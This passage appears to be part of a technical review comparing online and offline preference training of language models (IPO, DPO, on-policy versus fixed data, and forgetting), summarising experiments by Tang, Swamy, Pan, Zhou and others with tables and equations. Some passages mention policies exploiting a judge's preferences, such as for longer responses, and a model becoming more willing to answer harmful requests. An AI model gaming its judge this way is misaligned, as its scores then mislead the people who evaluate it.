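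The policies were T5X models with 770 million parameters. Tang and colleagues first fine-tuned them on both responses in every pair, so each policy began by writing roughly like the dataset. The offline arm then trained directly on the relabeled pairs. The online arm used the same pairs to train a preference model, also with 770 million parameters, which labeled fresh samples from the policy at every step. Both arms used the IPO loss, so they differed only in where the responses and labels came from.

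A method can look better because it has moved the model further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. They measured each policy's win rate against a fixed opponent trained online with the 11-billion-parameter judge itself. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy overfitted to an imperfect training signal. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two.

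The tuning favored the offline arm, which was tested with several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths, while the online arm had a single configuration. The comparison did not equalize computation, and online training needs more of it.

### Replaying the online run's data

Online training might outperform offline training because it sees more varied responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 128,000 labeled pairs from the online run (4,000 batches of 32). Training a new copy of the SFT model on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them.

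Shuffling keeps every prompt, response and label, but the data no longer matches the model's current state. Early in training, the model gets pairs that the online policy didn't generate until thousands of steps later. Near the end, it gets comparisons between mistakes that the online policy had long stopped making.

The shuffled data gave little improvement over ordinary offline training. Chat Arena was a partial exception, where results were much closer to the online run's. On the other datasets, variety alone cannot explain the gap between online and offline training. This doesn't contradict the coverage theorems, because the saved pairs cover what the online policy generated, and a different learner may drift toward responses they don't cover.

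Performance stayed about the same when the data was lightly shuffled and dropped only when the shuffling was heavy. A model can therefore learn from its own slightly outdated responses, which saves time because sampling after every update is slow.

### Better responses and better classification

Another possible explanation is that the original responses were too poor. Tang and colleagues took the final online policy, which had a very high win rate, and used it to generate both responses in every pair. The 11-billion-parameter judge then labeled the pairs. Offline training on them barely improved on the SFT model.

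In theory, it should have done better. If the data contain every possible response, IPO's ideal solution is the SFT policy with each response reweighted by its chance of beating a response from the policy that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption fails because a strong policy generates only a narrow range of responses. Its pairs may never include the errors that the weaker model makes, as in the earlier example, where no pair contained the confident wrong answer.

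They also varied who wrote each side of a pair:

| Authors of the two responses | Offline result |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, close to two SFT responses | Among the best |
| SFT model and online policy after 800 steps | Among the best |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 steps | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, both sides | Worse |

Having at least one response from a policy near the SFT model helped most. Greater contrast between the two responses did not help when both came from policies far from the starting point. This is evidence against version (b) of the immunity claim, at least for these models. The strong policy started from the same SFT model and so had the same pretraining, but training on its responses did not carry over well to what the weaker model wrote.

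Tang and colleagues then asked whether offline policies are simply worse at classifying preference pairs. A policy can classify a pair by comparing the implicit rewards of the two responses. Offline policies peaked at about 70% accuracy on the training pairs, while the separate preference models reached 70% to 90%, which supports the idea that a separate model gives a better training signal. But among offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate, and online policies wrote better even though their accuracy on the fixed pairs stayed around or below 50%.

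Likelihood displacement helps explain why policies that ranked responses better did not necessarily generate better ones. The preferred responses from the original dataset became less likely in all the runs, and they fell most steeply in the offline runs. But online training kept shifting probability toward the better responses among those the policy was currently generating. No policy could classify pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

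### A simpler loss and larger policies

Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair to see whether the push against dispreferred responses caused the gap. Online training still did better on most of the tasks, but offline training was at least as good on Chat Arena. Training on the shuffled data now worked about as well as online training, which it had not done with IPO.

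The order of the data therefore mattered much more when the loss also penalized a response. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response the model no longer writes does little to correct its current mistakes, and can raise the probability of responses nobody has judged. Tang and colleagues did not test this mechanism directly.

Tang and colleagues also trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. Larger policies performed better with both online and offline training, and the gap between the two remained. But offline training caught up somewhat relative to the best online result at each size. On two of the three tasks in this test, training on the shuffled data came much closer to the online result, while training on ordinary offline data caught up more slowly. Tang and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to solve the problem, but their results don't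 show whether the gap would eventually close.

The direction of the trend fits the immunity claim, but the support is weak. The online arm's preference model stayed at 770 million parameters, which may have limited the largest online policies and made the gap look smaller. In addition, the experiment varied model size but not the breadth of pretraining.

All these models are small and old by current standards, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger ones might behave differently. The simulated judge is another limitation. It gives both arms the same ground truth, which makes the comparison clean, but real people disagree with one another and notice things that an 11-billion-parameter model misses.

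### Why the two methods should match

The gap is puzzling because online training uses no additional human judgments. Its preference model learns from the same pairs as the offline policy, and sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer. Under the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory, processing data cannot add information about its source. If anything, passing the preferences through another model should lose some.

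Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, turn this into a theorem. Leave out the reference model for a moment. Fitting a reward model means finding the function $r$ that maximizes

$$\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

Offline training maximizes the same expression, with $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in place of $r(x,y)$. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, both maximizations end at the same function, $\log\hat\pi$ for some policy $\hat\pi$. The online method still has to turn this reward into a policy. With a bonus for keeping its outputs varied, the best policy is proportional to $e^{r}$, which here is $e^{\log\hat\pi} = \hat\pi$. For example, if offline training gives two responses probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, online training gets rewards of $\log 0.7$ and $\log 0.3$ and converts them back to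 0.7 and 0.3.

A second theorem extends this to DPO with a reference model, provided the policy class contains the ideal solutions. Neither theorem requires good data coverage. Both are compatible with the coverage theorems because a reward model with bounded scores and DPO's unbounded implicit reward don't represent the same functions.

The theorems also assume perfect optimization. Real training violates these assumptions, so Swamy and colleagues looked for which violation explains the gap.

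### Testing rival explanations

The experiments used Pythia models on the Reddit summarization task, with DPO as the loss throughout. The reward model started from the same SFT checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same human preferences, with only one extra layer to output a score. In the online arm, the policy generated 25 summaries per prompt and was trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest.

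The later conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates against human-written summaries, averaged over three runs with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human preference pairs | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| The same, with two passes over the data | 52.2% | |
| DPO on the SFT model's own summaries | 56.1% | 60.8% |
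| DPO on the human pairs, then on the resulting model's own summaries | 59.3% | 59.4% |

For the smaller model, a second round on its own summaries raised DPO's score by 9.6 points, while a second pass over the human pairs raised it by only 2.5. The extra round also improved the objective that both methods optimize, so the gain did not come only from exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

Swamy and colleagues call this online training, but the model wrote all of its summaries in one batch before each round of DPO. By the definitions used here, this is offline training on data that start out on-policy. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of using the model's own responses and a separate reward model, but not the benefit of continual sampling. Unlike the original pairs, the new pairs also contrast the best and worst of 25 attempts.

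The paper tests several explanations for the gap:

- More training examples might make optimization easier, even if they contain no new information. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points.
- Online training might stay closer to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes, but both arms used the same regularizer and the gap remained. HyPO's results also suggest that regularization is only part of the explanation.
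- Reward models might make better use of preference data from many sources. Replacing the human pairs with GPT-4o's judgments of the SFT model's own summaries removed that variety. DPO then reached 56.8%, and a further round on the resulting model's own summaries still raised this to 65.2%.

The last test also gives some evidence about whether it matters who writes the data. When the fixed pairs came from a variety of models, training on the SFT model's own summaries beat ordinary DPO by 6.4 points. When the SFT model wrote the fixed pairs too, the lead was only 2 points (58.8% against 56.8%). Much of the original gap may therefore have come from training on other models' summaries. But the labels also changed, and GPT-4o both provided them and graded the results, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of authorship.

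### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor a different explanation, that judging whether a summary is good is simpler than writing a good one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule for judging summaries, and the next stage finds a policy that scores well under that rule. This restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward. DPO has to search all policies, including many that fit the preference pairs but aren't optimal for any simple reward.

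The equivalence theorem seems to rule this out, since every reward corresponds to a policy and every policy to a reward. But converting one into the other can be hard. A reward model reads a finished response and gives it one score. To choose the next token $a$ after the text so far $s$, the ideal policy needs

$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y}e^{r(y)}$$

where the sum covers every response that begins with $s$ and then $a$. The policy must therefore account for how all possible continuations would turn out. DPO has to learn this more complicated quantity directly from the preference pairs, whereas online training learns the score first and uses computation to work out the rest.

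Several results support this account. Reward models did better than policies trained as classifiers from the same checkpoint, both on held-out pairs and at choosing the best of many new summaries. For a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a much smaller reward model chose summaries almost as well as one of the policy's own size, which suggests that judging summaries requires a smaller network than writing them.

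The account also predicts that the gap should disappear when writing is no harder than judging. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and another round of training on the model's own outputs raised this only to 23.2%. In another test, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a hidden reference summary's wording appears in the same order. A judge would need to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and 0.352 after the extra round.

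Other explanations also fit these two tests. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, each fixed pair was the best and worst of 25 summaries from the SFT model, so the offline arm had on-policy data too. A reward model without access to the reference text may also be too inaccurate to help.

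If the explanation is right, the gap should vanish with unlimited preference data. Swamy and colleagues found that it stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data (the smaller gaps in the table come from the later version). They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small to determine the best policy directly. This is possible, but it also means their experiments did not confirm the prediction.

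### What a separate judge contributes

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) tested the role of the judge more directly. They trained Pythia models on Anthropic's preference data, after relabeling it with a larger reward model whose judgments were treated as the truth. Their iterative version of DPO ran for three rounds. In each, the current policy wrote several responses per prompt, and a preference model trained on the same original pairs picked the best and worst.

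When labels were flipped at random, a policy trained as a classifier could memorize them all, while a separate preference model with the same underlying network stayed at chance. This flexibility is harmful when preferences are noisy, because the policy can fit the noise. A theorem in the paper bounds the error of a fitted preference model by $2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$, where $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of functions the model can choose from, $n$ is the number of preference pairs and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. At $\delta=0.05$, a model choosing among $2^{200}$ functions needs about eight times as many pairs as one choosing among $2^{20}$ to get the same bound.

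Zhang and colleagues then gave offline training some of the judge's knowledge without sampling new responses. Ordinary DPO treats each label as certain. If the preference model gives the preferred response only a 60% chance of being better, their method trains the policy toward a less confident preference. For Pythia 2.8B, the average win rates against two baselines were:

| Method | Clean labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time |
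|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.92 hours |
| DPO with the judge's probabilities | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 2.67 hours |

With clean labels, the judge's probabilities closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative training. They helped less in a test with Llama-3-8B, raising the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 18.2% to 19.3%. The main risk of online training is that the policy keeps training on the judge's mistakes. With 45% of the labels flipped, the preference model was so unreliable that each round of iterative DPO made the policy worse.

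However, the separate judge can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues used IPO to train a policy on shuffled pairs labeled by the online run's own preference model. The policy learned from the same judge but saw the pairs out of order, and it improved little on most datasets.

### Comparisons on newer models

Online training still mostly outperforms offline training in experiments on more recent models. These models have at most about 9 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading ones, but their pretraining and instruction training are much more advanced than the T5X models'.

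Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of timing especially well. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote all of its own training responses, even in the offline condition. The same judge also labeled the responses in every condition: an automatic answer checker for mathematics and an existing reward model for general instructions. Only the frequency of sampling from an updated model changed. The table shows accuracy on two mathematics tests and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 with two different judges:

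| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 21.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.3% |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 59.4% |
| Online DPO, updated every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 60.1% |

Offline DPO improved every score but gained only about half as much as online DPO. The model had written the data itself and both conditions used the same judge, so neither the source of the data nor a separate reward model explains the difference. The responses became outdated as the model changed, and broad pretraining did not make this harmless.

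Updating the sampling model occasionally recovered nearly all of the lost performance. In mathematics, updating it every 100 steps gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as updating it every step. This agrees with the tolerance for light shuffling that Tang and colleagues found. A pretrained model can apparently tolerate a moderate mismatch, which is a limited form of version (c), but the mismatch that builds up over a whole run is too large.

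In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found a similar gap when the fixed responses came from elsewhere. On instruction following, online training gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as offline training did. They then closed the gap without changing the fixed data. Their method regularly replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy and ignores tokens whose probability has moved too far from the reference.

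This is the best evidence among these comparisons that fixed, off-policy data need not be worse. However, the method matched online training when the starting model already gave the tokens in the data a high average probability, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that it works with arbitrary data. Pretraining may help to meet this condition, but a developer still has to check it for the particular dataset.

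Liu and colleagues explain the gap using prospect theory, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. Someone might treat a 20% chance of winning a large prize as if it were 30%, for example. They argue that on-policy samples better match people's impression of what a model can produce, and that limiting changes in token probabilities imitates how people misjudge them. They assume that people misjudge the probabilities of text in the same way as those of monetary gambles. The method's success doesn't depend on that assumption, since limiting large changes could help for the reasons that coverage theory gives.

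But offline training did better in at least one recent comparison. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B for Danish tasks, offline DPO improved on the starting model by about 0.6 points and kept that gain. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level and varied more. *CroCo* attributes this to the reward model being external to the policy. But Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for general instructions, and online training won by a wide margin. Errors by the reward model on Danish text could also be the cause, since repeated training on an unreliable judge's labels went badly in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

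## When fixed data from other sources works as well or better

Most of these comparisons favor online training, yet developers keep getting good assistants by training on responses that other models wrote. Version (c) of the immunity claim would explain this. If a model already writes good responses most of the time, it has little left to learn, and the source of its training data hardly matters. Experiments support only part of this idea. Fixed data from other sources can match or beat a model's own responses, but which works better can change after a single round of training, even though the model's pretraining stays the same.

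### When good responses are already likely

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, made version (c) testable by controlling how likely good responses were before training. In their toy problem, a policy wrote strings of ten tokens, and the reward peaked at tokens it wrote either rarely or often. They trained the policy on batches of its own samples, and with large batches most updates used samples from an outdated version of the policy. This slowed learning badly when the reward peaked at rare tokens, but much less for common ones.

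They then trained language models with rewards that depended only on response length. In one setting the best response was the shortest possible, which the model almost never wrote. In another it was a response of average length for the dataset. In a third, short responses were again best, but Tajwar and colleagues had cut 95% of the responses in the preference data to much shorter lengths, so that the data no longer resembled the model's output. The table shows how much fresh samples helped PPO:

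| | Data resemble the model's output | Data differ from the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Good responses already likely | Hardly at all (average length best) | Not tested |
| Good responses unlikely | Clearly (shortest best) | Most (shortest best, skewed data) |

Fixed data was also enough when the best responses were of average length. Fine-tuning on only the preferred responses worked about as well as DPO on the fixed data, and DPO on fresh samples did no better than either. In the other two settings, DPO on the fixed data clearly beat fine-tuning, and DPO on fresh samples beat both.

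The immunity claim needs evidence from the untested combination. In the average-length setting, the data looked like the model's own output, so the result shows that such a model tolerates old data but not that it tolerates data from a different source. The model also had little to learn, since it already wrote responses of about the right length.

It's also unclear how often good responses are already likely in practice. Tajwar and colleagues cite evidence that preference labels tend to favor much longer responses than the reference model usually writes, which puts ordinary preference training in the bottom row. When they trained Pythia 1.4B on AlpacaFarm, fresh samples led to higher rewards.

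One of their results favors data pooled from several models. DPO on AlpacaFarm lowered the probability of both responses in a pair, an effect called likelihood displacement. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely and the dispreferred ones less likely. They suggest this happened because the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair differ more in meaning, since one may come from GPT-4 and the other from GPT-3.5. The Mistral model was also five times as large, so the difference in meaning may not be the only reason.

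### Other models' responses first, the model's own later

Version (c) also predicts that off-policy data should work well for refining a capable model and badly for teaching a weak one. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* found nearly the opposite. The experiment gave three models two rounds of DPO. Each round used either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own responses to the same prompts, and one small reward model, PairRM, labeled every pair. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

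| First round | Second round | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

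In the first round, Zephyr, which started from a checkpoint that had only had SFT, gained 0.4 times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback. Llama-3, which had already been through its developer's full post-training, gained 3 times as much from its own responses as from that dataset. After one round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr also gained more from its own responses (12.5 points) than from more UltraFeedback (3.0 points).

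The paper explains this with two stages, which it calls preference injection and preference fine-tuning. In the first, the model writes few good responses, so it learns little from comparing its own outputs. Varied responses from other sources show it what the judge prefers. In the second, the model can produce good responses itself, and the quality of the data matters more than its variety.

To separate the effects of these properties from the effect of authorship, the researchers also trained Zephyr on Llama-3's responses, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Zephyr gained 5.4 points from them, about as much as from its own responses and far less than from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's responses, compared with 3.0 from more UltraFeedback, as the two-stage account predicts. But authorship also seems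 to have mattered, because Zephyr gained even more from its own responses at that point, although Llama-3 was still the stronger model.

A developer can estimate the stage before training. For each prompt, the judge makes four comparisons, pairing each of two responses from the model with each of two from the fixed dataset. If the model's own responses win less than half of the comparisons across all prompts, the model is in the first stage and should train on the fixed data. (A table caption in the paper describes the measure as the share won by the fixed data, but the algorithm and the results fit only the share won by the model's own responses.) At the start, Llama-3's own responses won 62% of the comparisons and Phi-2's won 23%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

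The stage therefore depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model, and the estimate mostly measures whether the fixed responses are better than what the model can already write. The rule picked the better data in eight of the nine cases above. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback then helped more. They won only 46% in a length-controlled comparison, so the judge may have been rewarding length. The rule also failed once with a different loss, SLiC-HF. Llama-3's own responses won 66% of the comparisons, but training on them cut its score from 28.9% to 12.7%.

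Zephyr's reversal is the most informative result on whether broad pretraining makes models immune to off-policy problems. Its pretraining was the same before and after the first round, yet UltraFeedback went from the best of the three data sources to the worst. So broad pretraining can't by itself determine whether fixed data is good enough.

### How good the preferred responses need to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied which responses a fixed preference dataset should contain. They collected five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from public datasets and Mistral models, ranked them with a reward model, and used pairs of them to train the SFT checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO. When the dispreferred response was always the worst of the five, using the best response as the preferred one instead of the second worst raised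 the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the preferred response was always the best, using the second best as the dispreferred one instead of the worst lowered the win rate only to 33.6%. Even the weakest pairs doubled the model's starting win rate of 12.7%.

Their theory gives one reason. Suppose the preferred and dispreferred responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimizes the DPO loss is then

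$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta=1$ and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, this policy is exactly $\pi_w$. Pan and colleagues conclude that the preferred responses limit how good the trained model can become. But developers usually set $\beta$ to 0.1 or less. The exponent is then at least 10, and the model can improve well beyond the preferred responses.

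In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. If the numbers of headings followed bell curves of equal width, the formula at $\beta=0.1$ would multiply the one-heading difference by ten and add it to the original average, giving 15.9, far below the measured 81.1.

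This is good evidence for version (b) of the immunity claim, because what the model learned from responses unlike its own carried over to its own writing. But the trained model turned almost every word into a heading, and it could not have learned where to stop from a comparison between two headings and three.

The effect was smaller but more useful on ordinary tasks. The same paper filtered UltraFeedback to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama 3. DPO on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered it to 56.1. At a larger scale, the Tülu 3 model performed as well over 11 benchmarks when trained on pairs from two small Qwen models as when trained on the original Tülu 3 data, which had relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as the judge.

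The paper finds that preferred responses only need to be about as good as the model's own, and that beyond this point the difference within each pair matters most. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred responses matters more. Better preferred responses raised win rates in chat by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the difference stayed about the same, but a larger difference raised them by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the preferred responses were identical. The choice of test may explain part of the disagreement, because a model can gain in chat by picking up the style of strong responses, while the first paper averages over tests that include mathematics, knowledge and coding. Both papers find that fixed data from other sources can work well.

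### Why the dispreferred responses should be the model's own

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) kept the fixed pairs but gave more weight to those that the current model might plausibly write. A response's weight is roughly the geometric mean of its token probabilities, adjusted for the model's general confidence. On UltraFeedback, this raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral 7B model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Ignoring who wrote the data therefore gives worse results, even for models with broad pretraining.

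They also compared data sources, using their weighted loss throughout. Mistral did slightly better when trained on other models' responses, and Llama-3 did better when trained on its own. This matches the pattern for Zephyr and Llama-3, but only partially replicates it because the Mistral model was an SFT checkpoint from the Zephyr project.

For both models, the mixture that worked best combined five of the model's own responses to each prompt with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because GPT-4 Turbo also scored the training responses and wrote the responses that the trained models were compared against on AlpacaEval.

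Zhou and colleagues then applied the weights to only one side of each pair. Weighting by the dispreferred response alone gave nearly the full benefit, while weighting by the preferred response alone was usually worse than ordinary DPO. Preferred responses can apparently come from other sources, but it matters more that the dispreferred responses are ones the model would write, as in the earlier example where no pair contained the model's own confident wrong answer.

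Pan and colleagues found that the dispreferred responses mattered little, but they were varying the quality of those responses, not who wrote them. In another test, they made 10% of the data on-policy by using dispreferred responses from the model itself. The win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, a larger gain than any they got by changing the quality of the dispreferred responses. When the preferred responses were poor, the same change raised the win rate only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Using 20% instead of 10% brought no further gain.

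Sampling the model's own responses also adds information only if someone distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones. Pan and colleagues prove that if the preferred responses are fixed and the dispreferred ones are sampled from the current model, DPO with a small $\beta$ is nearly the same as SFT on the preferred responses. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again the gradients of the two log-probabilities, each update is roughly proportional to $g_w-g_l$. The average of $g_l$ over the model's own samples is zero, because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, so they can't all rise at once. On average, only $g_w$ remains, which is the gradient SFT follows. In their experiment, this kind of online DPO reached 37.6% and SFT reached 35.8%, with similar results on other benchmarks.

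### Swapping in another model's responses

*CroCo* provides the main evidence that another model's data can work less well than a model's own. In its standard method, EuroLLM-9B wrote 64 responses to each prompt in seven European languages, and a reward model scored them. DPO then trained EuroLLM-9B to prefer the best response to one scoring about two standard deviations below the average. This raised scores on structured tests by about 0.55 points, averaged over the seven languages and over training on one language or all of them together. When the responses came from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, and everything else stayed the same, the average gain fell to about 0.15 points.

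The paper attributes the loss to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality, but the experiment can't separate the two. aya-3B has a third as many parameters as EuroLLM, and its responses received lower reward scores in every language. The researchers also didn't test the reverse swap by training aya-3B on EuroLLM's responses. Italian, with just three test sets, accounts for half of the difference, and without it the gain falls from about 0.45 points to 0.2. In Danish, aya-3B's data worked better than EuroLLM's own, with a gain of 1.7 points instead of about 1.

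The results are consistent with the view that another model's data may be of little use without being harmful. DPO on aya-3B's responses lowered EuroLLM's score by at most 0.7 points in any language. SFT on aya-3B's highest-scoring responses lowered the score in every language, by 2.5 to 10.3 points, but SFT also used a learning rate 40 times as high.

### Old samples from the same model

The case for off-policy training seems stronger in work on reasoning. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) trained models on samples from a copy up to 400 updates old. In coding, their method matched DeepCoder, a public model, with about a third as many generated training responses. On three mathematics competitions, it beat group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training reasoning models, even though their version of GRPO included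 a correction for outdated samples.

Let $\pi_{\mathrm{lag}}$ be the older copy that wrote the samples. For each problem it makes $G$ attempts $y_1,\dots,y_G$, an automatic reward $r$ scores them, and training minimizes

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{lag}}(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, correct attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, and $\beta=1$. Then $\hat V$ is about 0.36. The loss is lowest when each correct attempt is 1.9 times as likely as before and each wrong one is 0.7 times as likely. Because every response has its own target, the loss rises if a correct response becomes less likely, whereas DPO's loss can fall even when that happens.

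An earlier copy of the same model wrote all of these data, and the method regularly updates the copy and discards everything the previous one wrote. The penalty also keeps the model close to whichever copy wrote the current data, which the usual penalty can't do when an unrelated model wrote the preference pairs. The result extends Tang and colleagues' finding, from lightly shuffled data, that models can learn from their own slightly outdated responses. It isn't evidence that pretraining makes the source of the data unimportant.

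*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) goes further and recommends collecting the entire dataset before training a reasoning model. It argues that the growing mismatch between the model that wrote the samples and the model being trained may matter less for language models than in classical reinforcement learning. This comes close to stating the immunity claim directly, but the setting is again reasoning problems with known answers, so a verifier can check each response.

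### Conditions for general helpfulness

For general helpfulness, a developer can reasonably use fixed data from other sources if the preferred responses are about as good as the model's own or better. The four-way comparison of responses is an easy way to check this, provided the judge doesn't simply favor longer responses. The pairs should also differ clearly in the qualities the developer wants to improve and include the kinds of mistakes the model makes. If they don't, the experiments by Pan and colleagues suggest that adding a small share of judged responses from the model itself can help considerably.

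The check needs to be repeated after each round, because the dataset that helped Zephyr most at first soon produced little further improvement. Broad pretraining may make these conditions easier to meet, but it doesn't guarantee any of them.

Data that raises a model's chat score can still make the model worse in other ways. When Pan and colleagues built pairs from Open Assistant 2, a smaller public dataset, the best ones raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 20.9%. But accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 74.3% to between 66.5% and 72.7% in all seven combinations they tried. The gains from UltraFeedback are also almost all in helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues point out that the dataset doesn't cover safety, so a model could improve on every chat benchmark here and still become more willing to answer harmful requests.

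## How training on another model's text damages pretrained abilities

Broad pretraining does not make off-policy data harmless, because training on such data often damages the abilities that pretraining supplied. A model that learns a narrow task from another model's text can get much worse at mathematics, coding or following instructions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But careful training avoids much of the loss, and a little further training can reverse much of it.

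Most of this evidence comes from SFT, but it bears on preference training because each DPO update includes $g_w$, the gradient that SFT on the preferred response would follow. If another model wrote that response, DPO also pushes toward that model's way of writing. The push is probably weaker than in SFT because DPO penalizes movement away from the reference model and, when one model wrote both responses in a pair, much of their common style cancels in $g_w-g_l$. The SFT results are therefore more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting how much ability a DPO run will lose.

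### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They used either SFT on fixed answers or GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the new task and six older benchmarks. As the new skill improved, scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT. The drop was sharpest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains lowered the older scores considerably.

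To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to train to completion. They first trained a small network to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$, measured on the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

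Two models can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in KL divergence. Suppose the network sees an image of a 4:

| Answer | Starting model | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" (correct) | 60% | 74.25% | 1% |
| "2" (also counts as correct) | 20% | 24.75% | 98% |
| Any odd digit (wrong) | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 99% | 99% |
| KL divergence from starting model | 0 | 0.43 | 2.74 |

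Solution A takes probability from the wrong answers and keeps the original 3-to-1 ratio between the correct ones. A model learns Solution B if the labeler always chose "2".

On-policy training tends toward solution A because the model mostly samples answers it already favors, and the reward treats all correct ones alike. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\log\pi_0(\text{correct})$$

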